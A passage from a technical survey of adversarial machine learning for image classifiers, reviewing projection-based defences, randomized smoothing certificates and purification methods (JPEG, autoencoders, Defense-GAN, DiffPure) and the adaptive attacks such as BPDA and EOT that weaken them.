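Hendrycks and Gimpel tried to evade their own detector. They added a penalty to the attack that grows without limit as the spread approaches the edge of a normal range, set at one standard deviation either side of the clean average. The attack failed on every MNIST digit and on 92% of CIFAR-10 images. The MNIST failures may be due to the search method, because changing a border pixel by one grey level takes the image far outside the normal range, where the penalty, a logarithm, is undefined. Carlini and Wagner's attacks on the earlier components avoided this problem because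 they left the late components unchanged.

The two papers' results also differ on CIFAR-10, where the detector failed in Carlini and Wagner's tests. The size of the attacks probably explains much of the difference. Hendrycks and Gimpel's FGSM attack moved each value by 10 grey levels, for an ℓ2 length of up to 2.2. Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network with an average length of only 0.17. A detector can catch large perturbations and still miss those that are just large enough to fool the network.

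*Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* (2022) returned to the least significant components, arguing that a perturbation of a given length stands out more along a component with a smaller variance. Its plots show a clear separation for 1,000 clean and attacked images. But the paper assumes that the perturbation is independent of the data, and it gives only an upper limit on how far the perturbation moves an image along each component. An attacker who chooses a perturbation perpendicular to the least significant components doesn't move the image along them at all.

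### Attacks within the leading components

If adversarial examples rely on the late components, confining an attacker to the early ones should make attacks much harder. Carlini and Wagner tested this by rebuilding the defence of Bhagoji and colleagues. They trained 26 fully connected networks on between 9 and 784 components of MNIST and attacked each one with full knowledge of the projection. Networks with more than 25 components classified at least 97% of clean images correctly.

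The network that was hardest to attack used 25 components, and the average change needed to fool it was nearly three times as large as for the network that used all 784. If a network were equally sensitive in all directions, confining an ℓ2 attack to 25 of 784 dimensions would make the required change 5.6 times as large. The smaller gain suggests that the networks trained on few components were still quite sensitive along them.

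An ordinary convolutional network with no defence had a higher clean accuracy than the 25-component network, at 99.5%, and larger changes were needed to fool it. A defender who wants a robust MNIST classifier would therefore gain more by changing the architecture than by adding the projection.

Comparing fully connected networks with convolutional ones might be unfair, so Carlini and Wagner also tested the projection on a convolutional network. Such a network needs pixels in their usual places, so they projected each image onto the leading components and then converted the result back to pixels, as UUᵀ does. The network trained on these images reached 99% accuracy with 25 or more components, but it was no more robust than one trained on the original images.

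Bhagoji and colleagues had also seen only a marginal improvement with a convolutional network. They suggest that the projection removes local detail that the convolutional layers need. But a network with 99% accuracy has evidently kept most of the detail it needs to classify images. Another possible explanation is that a convolutional network shares weights across the image, so training also changes the weights it applies to the border, which may leave less sensitivity there for the projection to remove.

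### Later defences and how they were tested

Gupte, Banburski and Poggio (2022), in *PCA as a defense against some adversaries*, computed principal components separately for each image, treating its rows as the data points. Their defence first checks whether an image looks attacked. If so, it removes the image's components one at a time, starting with the least important, until the predicted class changes, then outputs the new class.

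On 500 ImageNet photographs, this recovered the correct class for every image attacked with the Carlini–Wagner method on ResNet-18, and for 83.4% on VGG-11. The perfect result is weak evidence for using principal components, because the Carlini–Wagner attack stops as soon as the wrong class is just ahead, which usually leaves the correct class in second place. Simply choosing the second-placed class gave the correct answer for 96.4% of the ResNet-18 images.

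Other attacks did far more damage. The defence recovered 37.6% of images after PGD with a budget of 0.05, and 28.1% after FGSM with a budget of 0.03. The one-step FGSM did better than the iterative PGD despite its smaller budget, which is again a warning sign. All these attacks were oblivious, and Gupte and colleagues suspect that an attacker who knew of the defence could bypass it. Such an attacker could also alter the components, because the defence computes them from the attacked image.

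More recently, Steunou and colleagues computed attacks through the projection. They trained small networks on 100 to 200 components of MNIST, which hold between 90% and 99% of the variance, and on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. They ran 40 steps of PGD and 20 steps of another iterative attack on the whole system, as well as FGSM and a gradient-free attack.

At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 on MNIST, FGSM reduced the accuracy of the ordinary PCA networks to below 80%, while the sparse PCA networks stayed above 95%. At 0.2, the ordinary PCA networks were close to random guessing and the sparse ones were still at about 70%. The difference was even clearer under iterative attacks. Each sparse component used only about 5% of the pixels, or roughly 39, which limits how many small pixel changes an ℓ∞ attacker can combine to shift the input along it. The choice of components therefore strongly affects robustness,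 but the experiments do not include a network without a projection, so they do not measure how much robustness either kind of PCA adds.

Bhagoji and colleagues had hoped to combine their projection with adversarial training. *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) tests this combination with a PCA projection built into the first layer of networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. The results suggest that the two methods conflict. Adversarial training also produced weights less closely aligned with the leading principal components than ordinary training did, so a projection that keeps only those components may remove directions that an adversarially trained network would use. Both datasets are simple, so the conflict may differ on photographs.

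### Removing the most sensitive directions

PCA chooses directions by how much the data vary along them. A defender could instead find and remove the directions in which the network is most sensitive. Johnson and Rim computed such directions in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (August 2026).

Johnson and Rim's method starts from the ReLU function, which sets the negative entries of a list to zero. For any particular list, subtracting its component along a single unit vector gives the same result. For example, subtracting the component of (3, −4) along (0, 1) leaves (3, 0). Every ReLU layer therefore has one such vector for each input. Multiplying this vector by the transposed weights of that layer and all the earlier ones gives a direction in the space of input images. They used a convolutional network for MNIST and rewrote its pooling layers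 as ReLU layers, which gave seven ReLU layers and so seven directions for each image.

They attacked this network using AutoAttack, with an ℓ2 budget of 10% of each image's length, or about 0.92 for a typical digit. The attack succeeded on 28.01% of the test images. Removing the seven directions from the perturbations lowered the success rate to 9.20%, while removing seven random directions instead lowered it only to 25.42%.

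Johnson and Rim did not run an adaptive attack on the projection, so the drop from 28.01% to 9.20% measures only how much those perturbations depended on the seven directions.

They also removed the directions from the perturbation alone, which requires having the clean image. A defender has only the sum of the image and the perturbation, and removing the directions from that sum would remove part of the image too, because clean images vary along them. The defender would also have to compute the directions from the attacked image, so the attacker could influence them.

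Another of their tests suggests that an attacker has good alternatives. They moved each image along one of the seven directions at a time, by up to three times AutoAttack's budget. This fooled the network on 7.79% of images, compared with a median of 1.88% for random directions. The network is thus unusually sensitive to the seven directions, but AutoAttack fooled it far more often with a third of the distance because it could combine them with other directions.

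## Certified robustness from projection and random noise

Attacks give only an upper bound on a classifier's robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in a stated region can change the classifier's answer for a given input. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and certifies to at least that radius. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy at that radius.

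### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing adds a certificate to any classifier. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of each copy, runs the network on all of them, and outputs the most frequent class. If p_A is the probability of that class and p_B the probability of the runner-up, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

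R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the output. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.25, R is 0.58 if the two probabilities are 99% and 1%, and 0.32 if they are 90% and 10%.

The proof works because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap heavily in distribution. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives the underlying bound. If a class has probability p and the input moves a distance r, that probability cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), whatever the network's architecture. R is the distance at which the leading class and the runner-up could become equally probable.

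The defender has to estimate p_A by sampling, which can take a million runs of the network for one certificate. Because p_A is estimated, the formula uses a statistical lower bound on it, and the system abstains if that bound is too low. The certificate has a small probability of being wrong, typically set at 0.1%, and it applies to the whole voting system, not to a single run of the network.

### Adding the noise after the projection

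*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) combined this method with a projection onto principal components. Let U be a matrix whose p columns are the leading principal components of the training images. The system computes Uᵀx, which reduces the input x to p numbers, and adds Gaussian noise to them. It then multiplies the result by U to get a full-sized image, which it classifies with a network fine-tuned on projected images. It repeats the process many times from the noise step onward and takes a vote among the predictions.

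Suppose the smoothing formula gives a radius R in the p-dimensional space. The attacker's change δ reaches that space as Uᵀδ, so the answer stays the same for every δ with

‖Uᵀδ‖₂ ≤ R

This condition does not limit the component of δ in the discarded directions. If the input has three dimensions and one direction is discarded, the certified region is an infinitely long cylinder. For images, the region is a p-dimensional ball extended infinitely along every discarded direction, although in practice the legal pixel range bounds it.

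The proof covers every δ that meets the condition, however the attacker found it. Even an adaptive attacker who knows the projection, the weights and the noise distribution therefore cannot change the certified prediction with a δ inside the region. The region extends without limit in the directions that the projection removes. This property comes from the projection alone, and a plain reset has it too. The noise adds a guarantee for the directions that the projection keeps.

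Awasthi and colleagues prove that adding noise only within a subspace gives the same smoothed classifier as adding noise of the same σ in every direction and then projecting. Pfrommer and colleagues' system is therefore ordinary randomized smoothing applied to a network whose first layer is a projection.

### Attacking the discarded components

To test whether ordinary networks need this protection, Pfrommer and colleagues confined PGD to the low-variance components. On CIFAR-10, these were the components outside the leading ones that hold 99% of the variance. With about four times the ℓ∞ budget, the confined attack succeeded about as often as ordinary PGD, and far more often than random perturbations of the same size. The network was therefore vulnerable along directions that a projection would remove.

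But the factor of four also shows that the leading components were easier to attack. The confined attack could still use about 80% of all directions. If the network were equally sensitive in every direction, an ℓ2 attack with that restriction would need a budget only 12% larger. The ℓ∞ figure would differ somewhat, but probably not enough to reach a factor of four. Two details of the experiment complicate the comparison. The confined attack took 5 steps and ordinary PGD took 40, so a longer confined attack might have needed a smaller budget. The network had also trained on images with noise in every direction, which probably made it less sensitive to the low-variance directions.

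In a second experiment, the researchers attacked smoothed networks with and without the projection. They limited the ℓ2 length of the perturbation along the high-variance components and varied the ℓ∞ budget. The table gives the accuracy under attack.

| Limit on the leading part | With the projection, all three budgets | Without it, budget 8/255 | Without it, budget 16/255 | Without it, budget 32/255 |
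|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 76% | 71% | 59% |
| 0.25 | 69% | 65% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 54% | 50% | 39% |
| 1.0 | 35% | 34% | 28% | 20% |

With the projection, accuracy does not depend on the ℓ∞ budget, as expected from the proof. The benefit is large when the attacker can make large changes to the discarded components, but only one to four points at the usual budget of 8/255. Both systems lose more than half their accuracy as the limit on the leading part rises to 1.0.

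### Volume and radius

Pfrommer and colleagues compare methods mainly by the volume of the certified region, counting only the part inside the cube of legal inputs. They kept 450 components for CIFAR-10 and 150 for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | Median certified volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary smoothing | 87.8% | 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ |
| CIFAR-10 | Projected smoothing | 85.8% | 10⁻³¹⁷⁵ |
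| SVHN | Ordinary smoothing | 92.6% | 10⁻⁴²⁸⁰ |
| SVHN | Projected smoothing | 91.4% | 10⁻¹⁵⁷⁸ |

The projection lowers clean accuracy by one or two points and multiplies the volume by 10¹²⁰² on CIFAR-10 and 10²⁷⁰² on SVHN. These factors are large because volume is a product over 3,072 dimensions. Making a region 2.5 times as long in each one multiplies its volume by about 10¹²⁰². Even the tiny volume for ordinary smoothing on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a ball with a radius of about 0.5.

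An attacker looks for the shortest way out of the region, and volume does not measure that distance. A rectangle 0.2 wide and 20 long has the same area as a square with sides of 2, but its nearest edge is 0.1 from the centre, compared with 1 for the square. In *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) state that when noise strength differs between coordinates, the certified radius is proportional to the smallest noise scale, while the volume depends on the geometric mean of all the scales. They treat volume as an auxiliary measure, not a formal guarantee.

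With projected smoothing, the smallest perturbation that leaves the certified region lies entirely within the kept components and has length R. In the paper's CIFAR-10 plot, R is very similar to the radius from ordinary smoothing, so the guarantee against an attacker with an ordinary ℓ2 budget is about the same. The certified region's extra volume matters if the attacker can make large changes that lie mostly in the discarded directions.

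The reported volumes are also a poor guide to R because the calculation can replace R with a smaller radius. The exact volume is too hard to compute, so the paper uses a lower bound that multiplies the volume of the p-dimensional ball by the room left for extending it inside the cube. A wider ball leaves less room, so the bound can fall as R grows, and the calculation uses a smaller radius whenever that gives a larger bound. With 450 components and the paper's typical values for an image, this smaller radius is about 0.015, so two otherwise similar images with certified radii of 0.1 and 1.0 would get the same volume.

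### More noise in fewer directions

Awasthi and colleagues used a projection to increase the radius itself. R is proportional to σ, so more noise gives a larger radius as long as the network still recognises the images. Noise in all n input dimensions has a typical length of σ√n, so for an image of length √n, σ has to stay well below 1 or the noise obscures the image. Noise confined to r dimensions has a typical length of σ√r, so σ can rise to about √(n/r) before the noise is as long as the image.

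They kept 200 components for each of CIFAR-10's three 1,024-value colour channels, so √(n/r) is 2.26. This limit is optimistic, because the noise that the projection removes may not have been doing much harm. A network could learn to ignore noise in directions where images hardly vary, whereas noise along the kept components hides the content. In the experiments, half this factor worked best, so σ was only about 13% higher than in the comparison method.

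That comparison method, from Salman and colleagues (2019), trains a smoothed classifier on attacked inputs without a projection. Both methods let the defender trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy at large radii. On CIFAR-10, for a certified accuracy of at least 35% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, clean accuracy was about 65% with the projection and about 50% without it. At very small radii, the method without the projection did better, because the projection discards some useful detail.

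### From an ℓ2 to an ℓ∞ guarantee

Gaussian smoothing gives an ℓ2 radius, but many attacks have an ℓ∞ budget. If each of n coordinates changes by ε, the change has ℓ2 length ε√n. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R therefore covers an ℓ∞ budget of R/√n. For a CIFAR-sized input, √n is 55.4, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers only about 2.3 grey levels. Covering the usual 8 grey levels would take an ℓ2 radius of 1.74.

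With a projection Π in front of the network, only the length of Πδ matters. The ∞→2 operator norm of Π is the greatest ℓ2 length that Πδ can have when no coordinate of δ changes by more than 1:

‖Π‖∞→2 = max ‖Πδ‖₂ over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 1

After the projection, an ℓ∞ change of size ε has an ℓ2 length of at most ε‖Π‖∞→2, so the certified ℓ∞ radius is at least R/‖Π‖∞→2. For a projection onto r dimensions, ‖Π‖∞→2 lies between √r and √n.

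Suppose an input has four coordinates and the ℓ2 certificate has a radius of 0.1. Without a projection, the norm is √4 = 2, so the certified ℓ∞ radius is 0.05. A projection that keeps only the first coordinate has a norm of 1, which doubles the ℓ∞ radius to 0.1. A projection onto the direction (1, 1, 1, 1) also keeps one dimension, but it does not shrink an equal change of ε in all four coordinates. That change has length 2ε, so the norm is still 2 and the ℓ∞ radius stays at 0.05.

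A mask that resets single pixels always reaches the lower limit, the square root of the number of signal coordinates. Bai and colleagues' expanded images have 76,800 values, of which 3,072 are original. Resetting the rest reduces the norm from 277 to 55.4, so the same ℓ2 certificate covers an ℓ∞ budget five times as large. But the norm is also 55.4 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 image, so the reset only removes the disadvantage that the inserted pixels created.

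The norm of a projection onto principal components can be close to the upper limit, since most components spread their weight over many pixels. Awasthi and colleagues therefore used sparse PCA to search for a projection with a lower norm. Computing the norm exactly is NP-hard, meaning no efficient method is known for all cases. They developed a fast algorithm for an upper bound, which is enough for a valid certificate. The norm of a projection onto 600 dimensions can be anywhere from 24.5 to 55.4, and the bound for theirs was 30.2. With this projection, the same ℓ2 radius covers 1.8 times the ℓ∞ budget it would otherwise cover.

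In these ℓ∞ results, ε limits changes to an image's discrete cosine transform (DCT) coordinates rather than its pixel values. The DCT describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, and each coordinate is the strength of one pattern. The certified accuracies are therefore not comparable with results at a pixel budget of 8/255. The researchers argue that a change has to be small in DCT coordinates to be invisible to people.

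### Noise in a subspace without a projection

Some recent methods confine the noise to a subspace but leave the projection out of the classifier. The certificate then covers only changes within the subspace, because a change in any other direction reaches the network in full.

Adding noise to only some of the input features is enough if the attacker can't change the others. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) studied language models that classify network traffic as harmless or malicious. An attacker can directly set only 14 to 27 of the features that describe a connection, depending on the dataset, and Li added noise to those alone. With 14 features, an ℓ2 radius of 0.05 × √14, or about 0.19, covers a change of 0.05 to each.

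The method's certified accuracy was up to 72 percentage points higher than with smoothing that adds noise to every feature. Most of this gap arose because the comparison used a model trained with noise on only the attacker's features. Against a model trained with noise on every feature, the advantage on one dataset was 4 to 19 points. Adding noise to a random set of features of the same size gave results within 2 points of the method's on average. Matching the noise in training to the noise in certification therefore mattered more than choosing the right subspace, although noise on a random set of features does not certify robustness to the changes an attacker can make.

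Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, find the 500 training images closest to an input and add noise along the principal components of that group, with more noise in directions where the images vary more. The certified region is an ellipsoid inside the span of those components, so it excludes the directions in which the region certified by Pfrommer and colleagues extends without limit. This suits their aim of stability under natural variation, such as a slightly different smile, rather than defence against an attacker.

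Their method certified 92% of 100 images at σ = 0.5 on a test of whether a face is smiling, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing. However, the two methods add different amounts of noise at the same σ, because theirs multiplies σ by the local variation. In one example from another of their experiments, ordinary noise moved the input a distance of 90 and theirs moved it 5.

Noise that depends on the input can also invalidate the certificate, which requires the same noise distribution for the clean image and every perturbed version of it. A deployed system receives only the perturbed image and would choose its noise from that. Niazi and colleagues use the noise distribution chosen for the clean image for every perturbed version too, as Hong and colleagues do in the input-adaptive version of their method. The resulting certificate applies to a classifier that a defender could run only with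 access to the clean image. Using the same projection and σ for every input avoids this problem.

### Projecting noisy copies or discarding them

A defender might also discard noisy copies that look unlike the training data and count votes only among the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that this can invalidate the certificate. Suppose the system discards nine copies in ten, and 90% of the rest vote for one class. Then 9% of all copies were both kept and assigned to that class, and the smoothing proof applies to this 9% rather than the 90%. The share of copies that the system keeps can change as the input moves, so the 90% can change much faster than the formula allows.

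They tested a CIFAR-10 classifier that keeps only copies on which the network is more than 90% confident. Putting the share of the remaining votes into the formula gave an apparent certified accuracy of 60.1% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. A valid calculation for the same classifier gave 32.0%, less than the 39.2% without filtering. In a separate search of 128 images, they confirmed that the answer changed inside the claimed radius for 12 images.

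A fixed projection after the noise avoids this problem because it treats every copy the same way and discards none. Filtering is also safe if the set of accepted inputs is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A linear subspace with a margin of fixed width around it is convex, but a curved data manifold with such a margin generally is not.

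## Learned and non-linear projections, and attacks through them

If natural images lie near a curved set, no single subspace fits them well. A defender can try to replace each input x with Π(x), the closest point of that set. Unlike projection onto a subspace, Π can increase the ℓ2 distance between two inputs.

Suppose the set is a circle of radius 1 and the clean input is (1, 0). If an attacker moves the input just past the centre, a change slightly longer than 1, the closest point on the circle becomes (−1, 0), which is 2 away from the clean input. For any set that contains the clean input, the projection is at most twice as far from the clean input as the attacked input is. If the attacker's change is δ, the attacked input is at most ‖δ‖ from the set, so its projection is at most 2‖δ‖ from the clean input.

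Nobody has a formula for the set of natural images, so defenders use substitutes. Each one below takes an image and returns another of the same size for the classifier.

| Defence | What plays the part of Π | Why clean images change |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Rounding the strengths of wave patterns | Rounding discards fine detail |
| Autoencoder | Compressing the image to a short code and rebuilding it | The code is too short to hold everything |
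| Generator search | Finding the closest image that a trained generator can produce | The generator cannot produce every image |
| Diffusion purification | Adding noise and then removing it | The noise hides detail, which the denoiser has to guess |

### JPEG compression as a rough projection

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and measures the strength of 64 wave patterns in each block. It then rounds each strength to a multiple of a fixed step, with larger steps for finer patterns. Compressing the result again with the same settings changes almost nothing, so JPEG behaves like a projection, but its possible results form a grid of separate points rather than a subspace.

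Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, reasoned that because ImageNet consists of JPEG files, a perturbation will almost certainly move an image off the set of possible JPEG images, and that compression might move it back. They used FGSM to attack OverFeat, an ImageNet classifier with 58% clean accuracy, then compressed the attacked images.

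| FGSM budget | Accuracy after the attack | Accuracy after the attack and JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% |

A control experiment replaced the change that JPEG makes to an attacked image with the same values shuffled among the pixels. With the smallest budget, accuracy fell to 7%. The recovery therefore depends on the direction of JPEG's correction, not just its size.

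The step sizes may explain why the recovery fades. At the quality setting in this experiment, the standard steps for brightness range from about 5 for coarse patterns to about 60 for the finest. Changing all 64 pixels of a block by one grey level shifts a typical pattern's strength by about 1, which rounding often cancels. Changing them by 10 grey levels shifts it by about 10, and most of that shift survives rounding in the coarse patterns. Clean images change too, because rescaling and cropping had moved the photographs off their original JPEG grid.

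### Attacking a step that has no useful gradient

These attacks on OverFeat were oblivious. An adaptive attacker faces the difficulty that rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, since a tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value the same. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced a way around this in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defender's step g normally on the way forward. On the way back, when calculating the gradient, the attacker replaces the derivative of g with that of a simpler function. If g returns something close to its input, the identity is a natural choice, and the gradient becomes

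∇ₓL(g(x), y) ≈ ∇L, evaluated at g(x)

For a mask that resets single pixels, under an ℓ∞ budget, the identity approximation gives exactly the same result as the masked gradient, because its only wrong entries are for pixels that the defender overwrites. For other projections the gradient is inexact, so the attack usually needs more iterations. If the identity is a poor match, the attacker can use another smooth function that resembles g, but the forward pass must still use g itself. Using the substitute in both directions was completely ineffective against one of the defences that Athalye and colleagues attacked.

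If the defence includes a random step, the attack needs another adjustment. The attacker wants to raise the average loss over the defence's possible random choices, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. So at each iteration the attacker runs the defence several times with fresh random draws and averages the gradients, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). One defence, which randomly resized and padded ImageNet photographs, kept 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack its designers tried. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0% using EOT and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, about 8/255. They also used BPDA, EOT or both to break a group of five image transformations, including JPEG compression, at the smallest budget their designers had considered.

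### Keeping only the strongest frequencies

*Thwarting Adversarial Examples: An L0-Robust Sparse Fourier Transform* (Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, 2018) proposes a defence against attackers who change only a few pixels but may change those by any amount. The defence represents the image as a sum of wave patterns, keeps the k strongest and discards the rest. Each choice of k patterns defines a different subspace, and the defence has to pick one of these many subspaces for each input.

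The defence assumes that an image concentrates its energy in a few patterns, while a single altered pixel spreads its energy over all of them. In a 28 by 28 image, changing one pixel by its full range shifts a typical pattern's strength by only 1/28, or 0.036. But an attacker can choose which pixels to change. Changing fifteen pixels at the peaks and troughs of one pattern, in matching directions, can shift its strength by about 1.

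Bafna and colleagues proved that their algorithm approximately recovers the original pattern strengths when few pixels have changed, and tested it against existing few-pixel attacks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The remaining error can still be large enough to change the predicted class. Tramèr and colleagues broke the defence with an adaptive attack that took the transform into account. As long as the choice of patterns stays the same, the step is a linear projection, so an attacker can differentiate through it.

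### Autoencoders and generators

An autoencoder learns its projection from clean images. Because it is a neural network, putting it in front of a classifier produces a deeper network whose gradient can be computed exactly. Its training does not determine how it responds to inputs unlike the training data. In an early test by Gu and Rigazio, which Dziugaite and colleagues describe, an autoencoder removed adversarial noise well, but the autoencoder and classifier together were less robust than the classifier alone. Gu and Rigazio then trained an autoencoder to be less sensitive to changes in its input, and attacks needed larger changes to succeed.

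MagNet (2017) uses autoencoders to detect attacked images and to repair the ones it accepts. Carlini and Wagner attacked it the same year and described it in their paper's title as "not robust to adversarial examples".

Defense-GAN uses a generator G, a network trained to turn a short list of random numbers z into a realistic image. Given an input x, the defence runs gradient descent from several random starting points to search for the z that makes G(z) as close as possible to x, then passes G(z) to the classifier. Its designers attacked it by differentiating through the whole search. On MNIST, with no limit on the ℓ2 size of the change to each image, they fooled their strongest model on fewer than 5% of images.

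*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports two better attacks. The first exploits the weakness described earlier by searching for adversarial images among the generator's own outputs. Assuming a perfect search by the defence, it succeeded on every image with an average ℓ2 change of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the undefended classifier. The real Defense-GAN resisted this attack because its search is imperfect and does not return such an image unchanged. The second attack therefore ran the real search and used BPDA. It reduced accuracy to 55% with changes of up to about 4.0, which is large for a digit whose total ℓ2 length is about 9. Some of the remaining robustness thus comes from errors in the search, which are hard to rely on.

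A similar defence, PixelDefend, searches near the input for an image that a generative model considers more probable. In the original paper, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. BPDA reduced this to 9% by using the identity to approximate the projection in the backward pass.

*Invert and Defend* (Lin, Samangouei and colleagues, 2019) introduced InvGAN, which made the search faster and more accurate. It trains a second network to predict a good starting z, so one search replaces several. The table compares InvGAN with Defense-GAN under an oblivious Carlini–Wagner attack and under BPDA.

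| Dataset | Undefended clean accuracy | Defence | Clean accuracy | Oblivious attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | Defense-GAN | 98% | 96% | 79% |
| MNIST | 99% | InvGAN | 99% | 99% | 87% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92% | Defense-GAN | 81% | 80% | 59% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92% | InvGAN | 88% | 87% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | Defense-GAN | 44% | 44% | none given |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | InvGAN | 66% | 58% | none given |

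On CIFAR-10, BPDA added so much visible noise that Lin and colleagues left out the result. They take this as a sign that InvGAN is hard to attack with small changes. But the defence misclassifies a third of clean CIFAR-10 images because the generator cannot reproduce them well enough.

They also noticed that attacks on the bare classifier mostly altered the background of MNIST digits, whereas attacks on the whole system had to erase parts of the strokes. This observation comes from looking at sample images, but it fits the account of constrained coordinates. The background is nearly constant around a digit, and a generator trained on digits does not reproduce stray marks there, so an informed attacker has to change the digit itself. The attack on the generator's outputs shows that this can take changes only about 1.5 times as large as usual.

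### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned one into a defence called DiffPure. It first mixes the input x with fresh Gaussian noise z:

x′ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z

The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. With the standard noise schedule and the setting for CIFAR-10, α is about 0.90. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 43 grey levels relative to the image, about five times the usual attack budget of 8.

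Π has no fixed set of points that it leaves unchanged here, and the same input gives a different output each time. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. They also bound the distance between the clean image and the purified one, and the bound grows with the amount of noise. The noise must be strong enough to remove the attack without destroying the content. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.03% at a lower noise setting and 89.02% at the main one.

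In the original tests, DiffPure had an accuracy of 70.64% under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same architecture without extra training data. The attack was adaptive, but its gradients were approximate. Denoising takes about 100 steps, and an ordinary gradient calculation needs too much memory because it stores the intermediate results of every step. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards but accumulates numerical errors.

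When they removed the randomness from the denoising steps, clean accuracy rose slightly, to 90.79%, but accuracy under attack fell to 39.86%. They suggested that randomness makes the defence stronger. But it also makes the attacker's gradients noisier, which would raise the measured accuracy under attack even if the defence were no stronger.

### What exact gradients changed

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, showed that a better approximation of the gradient removed much of DiffPure's advantage. They used fewer, longer denoising steps only when calculating the gradient, so that the calculation fitted in memory. The resulting attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to below 50%.

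An attacker can also get the exact gradient by checkpointing, that is, saving only the image after each step and recalculating everything else when needed. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) found that this keeps memory use constant and roughly doubles the time. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found faults in earlier checkpointing software, including rounding errors that made the recalculated steps occur at slightly different times from the originals. DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 62.11% in an earlier test with supposedly exact gradients, and 48.05% with the corrected version.

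The next table collects results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The last three rows use a larger classifier than the others.

| Test | Gradient | Purified copies per image | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | 1 | 89.02% | 70.64% |
| Du and colleagues | BPDA | 50, averaged | 93.72% | 86.08% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | 50, averaged | 93.33% | 42.75% |
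| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | 1 | 89.46% | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | 20, all must be right | 89.46% | 30.86% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | 10, all must be right | 89.06% | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | 10, majority vote | 91.02% | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | 128, majority vote | 92.19% | 47.72% |

Evaluating with BPDA overstated the accuracy by 43 points. The identity function approximates JPEG compression reasonably well, because compression returns nearly the same image, but it is a poor approximation of a process that adds heavy noise to the image and then reconstructs it.

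How the experimenter counts a success also matters, because a random defence can classify the same image correctly one time and wrongly the next. If an attacker can submit an image repeatedly, as a spammer can, one failure in ten may be enough, so the relevant figure is 17.19%. Voting over many copies helps but takes time. On an A100 data-centre graphics processor, purification and classification took 6.54 seconds with 10 copies and 26.53 seconds with 128.

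The leading adversarially trained model on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at the same budget, without purification. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, DiffPure's originally reported robust accuracy was 44.39% with one architecture, compared with 39.25% for an adversarially trained network of the same type. When attacking DiffPure with exact gradients, Du and colleagues measured 34% on 100 images, and Kassis and colleagues measured 29.69% on 256 images using a majority vote. DiffPure's clean accuracy is still higher, at 77% to 81% compared with 68.46% for the adversarially trained network.

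Other purifiers lost even more. GDMP, a diffusion purifier, steers each denoising step towards the original input to preserve its content. Kassis and colleagues list its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under four attacks, each judged on one purified copy: 90.06% under an oblivious attack, 75.59% under BPDA, 24.53% with Lee and Kim's shortened denoising, and 19.53% with exact gradients. MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only for steering. Its reported accuracy of 92.67% fell to 25.78%, even with a majority vote, once the attack software included the gradient through the steering. Du and colleagues tested an older type of purifier that takes 1,500 small random steps towards more probable images. Its accuracy was about 50% under BPDA and 6.08% with exact gradients.

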